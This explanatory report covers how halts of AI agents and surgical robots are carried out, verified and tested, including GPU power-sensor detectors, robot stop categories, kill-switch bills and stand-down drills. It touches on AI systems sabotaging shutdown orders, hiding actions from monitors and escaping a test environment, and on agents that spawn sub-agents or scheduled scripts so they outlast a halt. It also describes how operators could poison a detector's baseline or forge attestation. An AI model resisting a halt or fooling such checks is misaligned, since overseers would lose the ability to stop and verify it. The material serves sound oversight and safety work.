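With sensors outside the machine, an auditor doesn't have to trust anything inside it. A chip draws current when it computes, and the auditor can measure that current without the operator's help. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work, which was idling and running a small language model. The detector raises an alarm when the current departs from the patterns of that work, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

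On the test day, Kimpson hid short training runs within the permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It also flagged almost all undeclared work unrelated to AI. This is useful for verifying a halt, because the auditor can declare idling the only permitted state and does not have to guess what a disobedient agent might do.

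However, Kimpson did not test such an idle-only detector, and idling was the less stable pattern. The detector that was tested flagged 0.1% of idle periods one day and 9% the next. The shortest hidden episodes lasted 5.1 seconds, but an agent may need only a second or two to write a payment request. The results come from one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and the operator in the experiment did not adapt its methods to the detector.

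A dishonest operator could also spoil the recordings used to set what the detector treats as normal. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden training run completely. It raised no additional alarms on permitted work, so nothing would have warned the auditor. He proposes running known forbidden work from time to time to check that the alarm goes off. The test work has to resemble what the operator might hide, because even the spoiled detector still caught obvious training. The auditor should rely on a quiet sensor after a halt only if they have already seen it react to a brief request to the model.

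Network sensors can detect activity that a power sensor on the GPU would miss, such as a script that sends payments without calling the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that both sides have inspected and that log a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. It combines them with power sensors so that each can catch the other's failures. The bank has its own simple network measurement, the list of payment instructions it has received since 10:06. An empty list is direct evidence that the agent is not paying from that account, though it could be active elsewhere.

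A halt is easiest to confirm when the hardware has no power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers disconnecting a whole data centre from its main and backup supplies. Inspectors could confirm this from its power draw, what they know about its generators, and perhaps thermal images. They could check single servers with cameras or visits. Cutting power to a whole building would also stop unrelated computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats powering down chips in front of inspectors from rival states as a last resort for when nobody trusts the monitoring, because the owners lose all the economic benefit of running their models.

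A single company loses much less by switching off hardware to prove a halt. Once a graceful halt has saved the unfinished work on another machine, the company can unplug the purchasing agent's server and let the auditor inspect it.

### Copies elsewhere and dishonest machines

Unplugging a server does not prove that no copy of the agent is running on another server. Barnett and colleagues think it is very hard to prevent the use of a powerful model once the public or malicious users have its parameters. For large models, inspectors can at least look for the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the location and owner of a random sample of AI chips, from the factory to their destruction, so that nobody can assemble a large undeclared cluster. These checks would be unlikely to find a small agent that rents one GPU. A more useful safeguard for the purchasing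 agent is that any copy would need the same payment key, which stays in the HSM.

Someone could also pass off an old sensor recording of a quiet GPU as a current one, so the auditor should own the sensor and its connection, as the verifier does in Kimpson's experiment. A photo of the unplugged cable could include a piece of paper showing that day's challenge.

Trusted processors are also vulnerable to physical attack. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that manufacturers offer TEEs to protect users who send their data to servers they do not control. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that somebody with physical access to a server could defeat this protection on recent Intel and AMD processors. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys, according to SecurityWeek, including attestation keys that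 also undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs. With such a key, a dishonest operator could keep the agent running and still produce valid evidence that the machine was clean.

According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Monfared and colleagues cite other low-cost attacks on Nvidia's system and note that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from what it promises to withstand.

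The risk from physical access to the hardware depends on who has to prove the halt to whom. If a company wants to check that its own agent has stopped on servers rented from a large cloud provider, an attacker would first have to get into the provider's building. But when a regulator or a rival state demands proof from the owner of a data centre, the party under suspicion already has physical access. The verifier should then give more weight to its own sensors and inspections than to a signature from the owner's chips.

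## Why a surgical robot needs a different halt

Unlike unplugging the purchasing agent's server, cutting power to a moving machine can hurt someone. A robot arm that loses power may drop its load, and a saw blade keeps spinning after its motor stops. Engineers therefore use several kinds of stop for machinery. A surgical robot needs a combination of them because its instruments may be inside a patient when it has to stop.

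### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in what happens to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine). The table follows the definitions in Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* and adds the closest software equivalent for each.

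| Category | What happens | Closest software equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power immediately, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. | Killing a process with SIGKILL |
| 1 | The actuators bring the machine to rest under control and then lose power. | Letting a program clean up before ending it |
| 2 | The actuators bring the machine to rest under control and keep their power. | Freezing a process with SIGSTOP |

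Category 0 is fine for a conveyor belt that friction stops almost at once. A heavy spinning drum is safer with category 1, because its motor can slow it down. Category 2 suits an arm that has to hold something up while stationary.

A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops, such as the red buttons on factory machines. Its first edition (ISO, 1996) required an emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode, without disabling equipment meant to free trapped people. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The engineering blog post *Stop Categories* explains that the standards do not permit category 2 in an emergency because leaving the power on exposes people to further hazards. It also says that a machine needs a mechanical brake if a vertical axis may collapse without power.

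Resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. The reset only permits a restart, which takes a separate command. Otherwise, a worker who released the button could set the machine moving while a colleague was still reaching into it. A halted software agent needs the same separation, so that clearing an alarm does not also restart the agent.

### How far a machine travels before it stops

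A moving machine cannot stop instantly. If it brakes at a constant rate, its stopping distance is:

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking begins and *a* the deceleration. The first term is the distance the machine covers at speed *v* during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Braking takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*).

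Suppose a factory arm moves at 1 metre per second, starts braking 0.1 seconds after a stop command and slows by 5 metres per second every second. It travels 10 centimetres before braking and another 10 while braking. At 2 metres per second, these distances rise to 20 and 40 centimetres, so doubling the speed triples the total. Harder braking would shorten the stopping distance, but the jolt might shake a load loose or, in surgery, tug on tissue that an instrument is holding.

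If a person has to press the button, *t* also includes the time they take to recognise the danger and react, which is usually much longer than any delay in the electronics.

### Why no single category suits surgery

A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so the arm may sag and push its instrument into an organ. Brakes can hold the arm up, but they don't control the grasper at its end. Without power, the grasper may open and drop the tissue or lock and keep hold of it, depending on its design. A category 1 stop is less abrupt, but it also ends with the power off.

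Category 2 keeps the arm up and the grasper closed, but the motors can still move if the controls fail, which is the hazard the emergency-stop rules are meant to exclude. Freezing a grasper is also unsafe if it was already squeezing too hard. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) lists excessive grasper force as a common error in gallbladder removal, where it can perforate the organ's wall and lead to an abscess.

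A surgical robot that holds still may leave the patient in danger. In a partial nephrectomy, which removes a kidney tumour but keeps the rest of the kidney, the surgical team usually clamps the kidney's blood vessels before cutting. If the robot halts partway through the cut, the kidney still has no blood supply. Opening the clamp would restore the supply but could cause heavy bleeding from the unfinished cut. The patient is safe only when somebody has finished or repaired the cut and restored the blood flow.

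### The protective stop in the surgical standard

The safety standard for robotic surgical equipment, IEC 80601-2-77 (*Medical electrical equipment*, 2019), defines a protective stop as an interruption that ends motion to control a risk while the system keeps its ability to help resume the operation. A person or the robot's software can start it. The stop can also switch off the energy to the instruments if the manufacturer's risk assessment calls for it. One annex has a table of the differences between a protective stop and an emergency stop, and another gives equations for stopping performance and minimum distances.

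The standard also requires the robot to avoid unacceptable risk when its control over an instrument's motion or information essential to the surgery, such as the camera image, degrades. It leaves the manufacturer to work out the right response for each operation, which makes sense because stopping the motion is sometimes only the first step in a safe response.

IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) is a draft of the standard's next version, so manufacturers may face different requirements in a few years.

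### A response for each phase

The safest reaction depends on what the instrument is doing when the halt arrives. The table sets out a reasonable response for four phases.

| Phase | Immediate response | What must keep working | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free motion | Brake and hold the arm still. | Support for the arm's weight | Withdraw the instrument once the path is clear. |
| Contact | Stop the arm and keep the grip within a force limit. | Control of the grip force | Support the tissue before releasing it. |
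| Cutting | Switch off the cutting energy and stop the arm. | The camera and suction | Check for bleeding, then withdraw the instrument. |
| Clamping | Keep the clamp closed and stop everything else. | The clamp and a clock | Let the surgeon decide when to open it. |

An automatic retreat is not always safer than stopping in place, because a hooked or curved instrument can tear tissue on the way out. Braking hard does less harm when the arm is moving freely, since it has more room. A clamp is the clearest example of why a halt shouldn't return every instrument to its neutral position, because a clamp's neutral position is open and it would release whatever it was holding.

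Yasar and Alemzadeh provide some evidence that errors differ between phases. Using recordings of suturing on a practice model, they compared the movement patterns of errors made during different gestures. The patterns differed strongly between four common gestures, including positioning a needle and pushing it through tissue. The other gestures had too few examples for a meaningful comparison.

They then built a monitor that first identifies the current gesture from the robot's movements and then looks for errors typical of that gesture. On a practice task with deliberately introduced faults, it scored 0.88 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, and its average reaction time was 1,693 milliseconds. On human errors in suturing, it scored 0.76, with an average reaction time of 57 milliseconds. At a cutting speed of 2 millimetres per second, an instrument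 would travel 3.4 millimetres in 1,693 milliseconds.

The monitor did not select a way to stop, so these results do not test the responses in the table. The monitor could also mistake one gesture for another. If a robot wrongly registered its grasper as empty, it might open the grasper and drop a blood vessel. When the phase is uncertain, the robot should switch off the cutting energy, hold its position and leave clamps and graspers as they are until a person has checked.

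### A kidney robot with four interlocks

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that cuts out kidney tumours by itself while a person supervises. One arm carries a depth camera and a thin electrosurgical needle, which cuts with electric current. The other arm lifts the tumour with a vacuum gripper. A neural network estimates the position of the tumour and the surrounding tissue from each camera image.

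The robot first cuts around the tumour and then makes seven to ten cuts underneath it, taking a new image before each one. It is meant to remove a 6-millimetre margin of healthy tissue with the tumour, because cutting into the tumour can leave cancer cells behind. Kilmer and colleagues tested the robot on phantoms, which are model kidneys cast in hydrogel from the scans of four patients. In eight operations, it made 77 cuts without cutting into the tumour.

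Four interlocks protect against unwanted movement or cutting:

- **Hardware controls.** An assistant can disable the software link through which the arms accept outside commands. The assistant also controls the power cable of the cutting tool and can unplug it to end the supply of energy immediately.
- **Motion halt.** The supervisor can terminate the program that sends movement commands. A watchdog in each arm's driver then stops the arm under control. This works even if the planning software is not at a safe point to stop.
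- **Speed limits.** The robot may move at up to 60 millimetres per second in free space, 5 near tissue, and 2 when cutting or moving inside tissue.
- **Plan approval.** The robot displays each planned cut and waits for the supervisor to approve it. Kilmer and colleagues consider this the main protection against unintended cutting.

When the assistant disables the command link, the motors hold the arms in place through gravity compensation, producing just enough force to balance their weight. This resembles a category 2 stop. Gravity compensation needs power, so if the supply to the arms also failed, only mechanical brakes could hold them up.

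The cutting current needs its own cut-off because the robot's software cannot control the electrosurgical generator, which a person has to switch on by hand. If the supervisor terminates the motion program during a cut, the arm stops but the needle may still carry current. It would then keep heating the same tissue until the assistant pulled the cable, so the supervisor and the assistant have to act together. A generator that switched off automatically whenever the arm stopped would remove this weakness, and the IEC definition of a protective stop allows this.

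### Three seconds for a person, milliseconds for a controller

At 2 millimetres per second, the needle takes three seconds to cross a 6-millimetre margin. Kilmer and colleagues describe these three seconds as the time the supervisor has to respond. The robot's electronics are far faster. After the supervisor terminates the motion program, the watchdog acts within one control period, which is 0.002 seconds for the cutting arm and 0.008 seconds for the gripper arm.

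The next table uses the stopping-distance formula to compare an immediate stop command to the cutting arm with one that a person gives after one second. The assumed deceleration of 500 millimetres per second squared is illustrative.

| Phase | Speed limit | Distance after an immediate command | Distance if a person takes one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free space | 60 mm/s | 3.7 mm | 64 mm |
| Near tissue | 5 mm/s | 0.04 mm | 5.0 mm |
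| Cutting | 2 mm/s | 0.008 mm | 2.0 mm |

During a cut, nearly all of the distance comes from the person's reaction time. Even the slower control period of the gripper arm would add only 0.016 millimetres at 2 millimetres per second, so a faster controller would barely shorten it. The speed limit helps much more, because at 60 millimetres per second the needle would cross the margin in a tenth of a second.

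In practice the supervisor may have less than three seconds, because the needle is sometimes closer than 6 millimetres to the tumour when it starts to turn towards it. In the eight successful operations, the closest point of the cut was on average 2.17 millimetres from the tumour, and a needle that turned towards the tumour from there would reach it in about 1.1 seconds.

A stop button also works only if the supervisor notices the mistake. During the deeper cuts, healthy tissue hides the tumour, and the supervisor may learn that the robot cut into it only when a laboratory examines the removed tissue hours or days later. Checking the plan before the robot cuts is more promising, much as a gateway can hold back a payment before the bank receives it. In the eight operations, the supervisors asked for a new plan 20 times because the estimated anatomy differed too much from what they could see.

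### What the robot's trials showed about halting

The eight operations included no emergency halt, but Kilmer and colleagues recorded one while testing a simpler method for comparison, in which the robot took a single image at the start and then assumed that the tumour moved rigidly with the gripper. In one of the four trials, the needle came too close to the gripper's vacuum pad. The supervisor terminated the motion program, and the tools did not collide.

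In the other three trials with the simpler method, the robot cut into the tumour and nobody stopped it, although the same interlocks were available. This doesn't prove that the supervisors missed the errors, because the researchers may not have wanted to interrupt a comparison. But it does show that a working stop button and a person watching are not enough to prevent a bad cut.

The single halt also ended the trial, which was an option only because the robot was operating on a phantom. With a patient, somebody would have had to finish the operation. The phantoms had no blood flow, so the researchers could not observe how a halt affects bleeding or how long a clamped kidney can wait. Kilmer and colleagues plan to test the system on live pigs and improve how it handles unexpected events such as bleeding.

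The robot has natural stopping points. After each cut, the cutting arm moves away to take a new image while the gripper keeps hold of the tumour. A non-urgent halt could wait for this moment, when the needle is out of the tissue and the software has a fresh view of the kidney. Each cut took 75 seconds on average, including images and arm movements, so the wait could last a minute or more. If the needle is heading for the tumour, the halt has to interrupt the cut.

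### When the stop system fails

In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when faults reach the safety system itself. They used RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon operates from a separate console. The robot is now old, but the principles behind its stop system are still common.

A surgeon has to hold down a foot pedal to move the robot's arms, and releasing it engages the brakes. A separate safety controller operates the brakes and monitors a regular watchdog signal from the main software. The signal works like a lease, because the controller puts the robot into an emergency stop if the main software stops renewing it. The main software is programmed to withhold the signal when it detects an excessive motor command.

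Alemzadeh and colleagues inserted faults into the control software while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement. They ran 2,146 experiments covering 45 scenarios. Most faults had no visible effect, or stopped the system before it could record everything. In nine scenarios, the software detected the problem and triggered an emergency stop. In six others, the safety system did not prevent the robot from moving unexpectedly. For example, a constant false motor command made both arms jump so sharply that their cables broke.

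False information about an emergency stop could also stop the robot. In one scenario, a faulty message made the main software treat the safety controller as if it were in emergency stop. The software then withheld its watchdog signal, which caused the controller to stop the robot. When the false messages were intermittent, the brakes sometimes engaged and released repeatedly, which put mechanical stress on the arms. If the fault was permanent, the robot returned to emergency stop after every restart.

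The safety controller also received no feedback from the brakes or the motor controllers, although the robot's original specification had called for it. It could order the brakes to engage but could not check whether they had. A software halt controller has the same flaw if it reports that an agent has stopped without checking for surviving processes.

The researchers also found that pausing a robot's software can make the robot move. Their first tool for inserting faults briefly interrupted the program, but the part that calculates the arm's movements has to finish each calculation within one millisecond. Even small delays in that part made the instruments vibrate and move unexpectedly. Freezing a purchasing agent doesn't change the payments it has already made, but freezing a robot's control program can be dangerous unless something else takes control of the motors first.

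These experiments show that particular failures can happen, but do not measure how often they happen in hospitals. The researchers chose the faults, tested only one research robot, and repeated the most damaging faults only a few times to protect it. The results are still a strong reason to test the stop system with its own sensors and connections broken.

### Failures during real operations

Alemzadeh and colleagues also analysed more than 10,000 reports of surgical robot problems submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013. Device or instrument malfunctions accounted for 88.3% of the reported events. These malfunctions included 536 system errors during procedures, 488 of which forced the surgical team to restart the robot, change the method of surgery or postpone the operation.

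| Response | Share of the 488 cases | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted the robot | 43% | 210 |
| Converted to another surgical method | 61.5% | 300 |
| Rescheduled the operation | 24.8% | 121 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some teams restarted the robot several times before giving up on it. Conversion was the most common outcome, so a surgical team needs to be able to continue without the robot and should have the instruments to do so ready before the operation begins.

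One report from 2012 describes a surgeon who lost control of the robot's arms about three and a half hours into an operation on the pancreas. The same error kept returning, and the team converted to open surgery. In a case from 2011, the surgeon lacked full control of the forceps, and the patient had a small bleed on a uterine tube.

Such reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because they do not count the operations that went well and hospitals may not report every problem. The figures also end in 2013 and describe an earlier generation of robots. They still show how teams coped once a robot had failed, and better hardware is unlikely to have made conversion unnecessary.

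### Handing over to the surgeon

The right handover depends on how much the robot was doing. In *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017), Yip and Das distinguish four levels of autonomy. Under direct control, the robot follows the surgeon's movements. Under shared control, the surgeon and the robot guide an instrument together. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task while the surgeon watches, as with the kidney robot. A fully autonomous robot would plan and perform the entire operation. They knew of no surgical system that could work without human involvement.

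The surgical standard assumes that a person stays involved. According to IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), regulators objected to the word "robot" because it implied that the machine performs the surgery. The committee agreed that the equipment only assists a surgeon, who keeps some level of control or supervision. The surgeon is therefore the obvious person to take over when a surgical robot halts, while an AI purchasing agent that halts overnight may have no one to take over.

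The surgeon may not be able to take over immediately. Yip and Das note that with the widely used da Vinci robot, the surgeon sits at a console in a non-sterile part of the operating room, while assistants stand beside the patient. If the robot fails, an assistant may have to hold tissue or control bleeding until the surgeon has put on sterile clothing. Under supervised autonomy, the surgeon also has to understand a cut they did not begin.

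A useful handover display would list the cuts already made, the tissue each instrument is holding, whether the cutting energy is off and how long the vessels have been clamped. The surgeon could then decide whether to finish by hand, close the wound or restart the robot. Finishing by hand may be quicker. In tests by Kilmer and colleagues, a specialist surgeon removed each tumour in an average of 3 minutes and 46 seconds, while the robot took about 12 minutes. Those times are for complete removals from phantoms, so a surgeon taking over a half-finished cut in a bleeding patient might need longer.

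The instruments also have to come out in the right order. At the end of a normal operation, the kidney robot withdraws the cutting arm, releases the vacuum and then moves the gripper away. After a halt mid-cut, releasing the vacuum would drop a partly detached tumour, so somebody has to support it first. Alemzadeh and colleagues add that a lack of tactile feedback can make it hard to remove a failed instrument safely.

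If the surgeon restarts the robot, it should take a new image before it moves. In a separate test with CT scans, Kilmer and colleagues' simpler method, which relied on an old image and assumed that the tissue had moved rigidly, put the centre of the tumour an average of 6.29 millimetres from its true position. With new images, the error was 2.13 millimetres. The tumour had changed shape as soon as the gripper applied suction, before the arm moved. A saved model of the kidney could be just as misleading after a halt, since a surgeon may have moved or cut the tissue.

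### Evidence that the robot has stopped safely

A motionless arm is weak evidence of a safe stop, since it may only be waiting for its next command. Several measurements together would be more convincing:

- Sensors in the joints show that the arm's position is constant, and the command link is off.
- The brakes report that they have engaged, if the stop relies on them.
- A current sensor on the cutting tool's cable reads zero.
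- The grip force or vacuum pressure is within its limits.
- The camera and the surgeon's own inspection show no uncontrolled bleeding.

The sensors should not all depend on the program that ordered the stop. Otherwise, a single fault could keep the robot moving and cause a false report that it had stopped. RAVEN II would have failed the second check because its safety controller received no signal from the brakes. Kilmer and colleagues suggest adding vacuum-pressure monitoring, which could have detected the three times their gripper lost hold of a tumour and a person had to reattach it.

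Attestation could later show that nobody had altered these readings, but the surgeon needs them within seconds and has no use for a signature then. The patient's condition also belongs in the record. A robot can pass every mechanical check while a clamped kidney nears damage from lack of blood, so the record should include when the clamp closed and who took responsibility for opening it.

### The robot and the purchasing agent compared

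| | Purchasing agent | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Cutting the server's power harms nobody directly but may lose records. | The cutting tool must lose its energy at once, while the arms may need power to hold still. |
| Time | Once the gateway is closed, settling a payment can take minutes or days. | The arm must stop within a fraction of a second, and a patient with a clamped vessel cannot wait long for the next step. |
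| Reversibility | Compensation, such as a refund, can offset many payments. | A surgeon can repair cut tissue but cannot restore it to its earlier state. |
| Saved state | The log, conversation and files may be enough to continue the work. | The records help the surgeon, but the robot needs new images before it moves again. |
| Who takes over | A recovery program or an accountant, often hours later | A surgeon in the operating room, with help from the assistants beside the patient |

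## What laws require and how a halt is tested

Lawmakers have drafted general duties to be able to stop certain AI systems. A law could hardly prescribe one procedure for all of them, since a purchasing agent and a surgical robot need very different halts. By early December 2026, the European Union had adopted such a duty but postponed it, and three bills on the subject had not passed the US Congress. The table compares Article 14 of the EU AI Act with two of those bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act.

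| Text | Who must be able to halt what | How fast | Saved state, rollback and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it. | No time limit | None of the three, but the system must reach a safe state. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies must be able to stop their most expensive models. | No time limit for the stop itself | Companies preserve the model and its operating data, and officials verify the halt. No rollback of actions. |
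| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors must be able to revoke an agent's access and actions. | At any time | Tamper-resistant logs. The sponsors' description includes no saved state or rollback. |

### The stop button in European law

Article 14 requires the provider (usually the company that develops the system) to include a stop button or similar procedure, which would usually be used by staff at the organisation using the system. The system must halt in a safe state, so fitting an off switch is not enough by itself. If a surgical robot dropped an organ when somebody pressed the button, its manufacturer would have trouble claiming that it complied, however quickly the motors stopped.

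High-risk systems include AI in certain products, such as many medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring. An autonomous surgical robot would probably qualify. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably would not, so Article 14 would not require it to have a stop button. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028, for products.

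### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is far more detailed. A company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users or only suspicious accounts, and shut the system down completely. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The purchasing company is far below these thresholds, but the developer of the model behind its agent might exceed them.

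The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had happened. Covered incidents would include an AI system sabotaging an order to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer never intended, even if no deaths or damage resulted. They would also include unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million in economic damage.

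After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (its parameters) and telemetry, notify users where possible and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for the stop. It relies on penalties of up to $20 million a day and a rule that an appeal does not suspend the order.

A halt poses little risk to the model's weights. The bill does not define telemetry, so the term could cover records of unfinished actions. Even if it does, the developer's telemetry would not include the payment log at the purchasing company's gateway. The bill mentions moving a service to a backup or an earlier version of the model, but not reversing an agent's actions.

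The bill's requirements for proving a halt are stronger. Once a company confirms a halt, Homeland Security would have to verify it through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. An inspection would be better evidence than telemetry from the company's own software, which has the same weakness as a halt controller's report on itself.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. The red-teaming exclusion arguably does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so it is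 unclear whether the incident would be covered. A clearer text would exclude only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

As of November 26, the bill was in the House Committee on Homeland Security, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't pass, it lapses in January and someone must reintroduce it. Democrats then take control of Congress, which could help, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support for mandatory kill switches in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

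### Other bills and official guidance

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to speed up the bill. Senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked the faster process but did not defeat the bill. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His question points to a drafting problem, because a duty that covers every use of a model needs a different definition of a safe halt for each use.

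The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses the more basic problem that many organisations do not know which agents are running on their networks. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them and revoking their access. OpenAI badly needed such an inventory in July. Agencies and federal contractors would have to build the safeguards in these standards into the agents they buy and use. For other companies, the standards would be guidance.

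Official guidance covers ordinary agents like the one that pays invoices, but it has no legal force. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's August advice calls for an immediate halt. The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May is more useful on protecting evidence. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with Trump in September is also voluntary. According to AP, it largely involves internal and external auditors assessing safety.

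### No switch reaches every copy

The main objection to these laws is that no single switch can stop every copy of a model. A company can turn off its own servers, but if it has published the weights, others may be running the model elsewhere. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu accepts that the AI Kill Switch Act as written would not affect such open-weight models. A company that offered one as a hosted service might still meet the bill's definitions, but an order could stop only the copies on that company's machines. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the government would depend on private companies' cooperation.

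A sudden shutdown can also harm people who did nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that build on the affected models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, Anthropic suspended two models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on June 12, 2026. Access returned on July 1. For almost three weeks, a company whose purchasing agent relied on one of those models would have needed another way to pay its suppliers.

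Both points are objections to a universal switch, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not propose. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the operating company would carry out any order and that officials would have no direct access to its servers. A legislator can require each operator to halt the systems it runs without claiming that this stops every copy. The duty would have applied to the agents in July, which ran on OpenAI's infrastructure, but it would do little about a stolen or published model on somebody else's computers.

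The bill would have Homeland Security consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether to respond in stages, for example by slowing a model or disabling one capability before shutting it down. Customers need their own plans for losing a service, since notice may come only with the shutdown. The purchasing company would need to decide who pays urgent invoices by hand and which other model could take over. An earlier version of the same model is not always a safe substitute, because related models may have to stop too, as several of OpenAI's did in July. Any replacement needs the same permission checks as a restarted agent.

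### A stand-down drill

In a stand-down drill, an operator orders a whole group of agents to stop and measures what happens. Suppose the company now has 12 purchasing agents. It first holds the drill in a copy of its systems with a simulated bank and mail server. The simulated bank keeps its own record of every payment, which the drill team can compare with the halt controller's record.

Some of the agents in the drill should be hard to stop. One has created a sub-agent on another machine, and another has scheduled a payment script for Friday. The team disconnects a third agent from the halt controller, so it can be stopped only when its lease expires. A fourth runs under a program that ignores SIGTERM. The staff on call know a drill is coming but not when.

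The team raises an alarm during normal work and records when the staff order the halt. After the halt, the team keeps the bank and mail server running and moves the test clock past Friday, because a drill that ended on Wednesday would miss the script. A recovery team then settles the unfinished payments and restores the agents' work on another machine, without the agents' help. Finally, an authorised person releases the halt, and the team checks that exactly 12 agents start.

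A group of agents can fail in ways that a single agent cannot. If the agents take invoices from a shared queue, the queue may treat a stopped agent as crashed and give its invoice to one that is still running. If the controller stops the agents one by one over a minute, the last agent could pay an invoice that the first had already paid. The controller therefore has to freeze the queue before it stops any agent.

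A test copy leaves out any agent that nobody remembered to copy, so the company should repeat the drill on a small part of the real system at a quiet time. It should also compare its register of agents with network traffic and the bank's list of active credentials.

### Measuring the result

Five measurements show how well the halt worked.

| Measurement | What to count | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
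| Time to the last external effect | Seconds from the signed order to the last commit at any outside service | Stopping the clock when the dashboard reports a halt |
| Unknown outcomes | Number and value of actions still unresolved at a set deadline | Recording a guess as a known outcome |
| State recovered | Share of interrupted tasks that can continue correctly from saved copies | Counting every file that opens |
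| Services harmed | Other services that fail because of the halt, and for how long | Watching only the halted agents |
| False halts | Halts without a valid cause per month of normal operation | Counting only those that occur during drills |

Each measurement needs its own limit. A single combined score would be misleading because an operator can improve one measurement at the expense of another. For example, cutting all network access might shorten the time to the last effect but leave dozens of payments unresolved. The time should also be that of the slowest agent, not the average, because 11 agents that stop in two seconds do not make up for one that keeps making payments all afternoon.

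False halts take longer to measure than the rest. If a system runs for 90 days without one, and false halts occur independently at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as one every 30 days (at 95% confidence). This upper limit is three divided by the number of days observed. A company's report of no false halts after one week is therefore weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as three a week.

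Searches up to early December 2026 found no published results from a stand-down drill that measured these five quantities for a group of AI agents. Khan's tests of cancelled runs and Xu's simulated crashes cover parts of a halt. OpenAI's shutdown in July was a real emergency with no planned measurements. Companies may have run private drills, but outsiders cannot yet compare different operators' halts.

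### Injecting faults at every stage

A drill that goes smoothly tests only the easy cases. Fault injection tests harder cases by causing failures on purpose, as Alemzadeh and colleagues did with their surgical robot. For an agent, the tester triggers the halt along with a fault at each stage of an action.

| Stage when the halt arrives | Injected fault | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
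| Proposed | The harness repeats the request ten times. | The gateway refuses all ten. |
| Recorded | The log's disk is full. | The gateway sends nothing that it cannot record. |
| Staged | The gateway crashes and restarts. | The queue stays closed. |
| Sent | The network delays the instruction. | The outcome stays unknown until the bank can settle it, and nobody sends a second instruction. |
| Committed | The bank's reply disappears. | A query finds the payment, and the recovery program records it once. |
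| Acknowledged | The agent dies before updating the ledger. | The recovery program completes the ledger from the gateway's log. |

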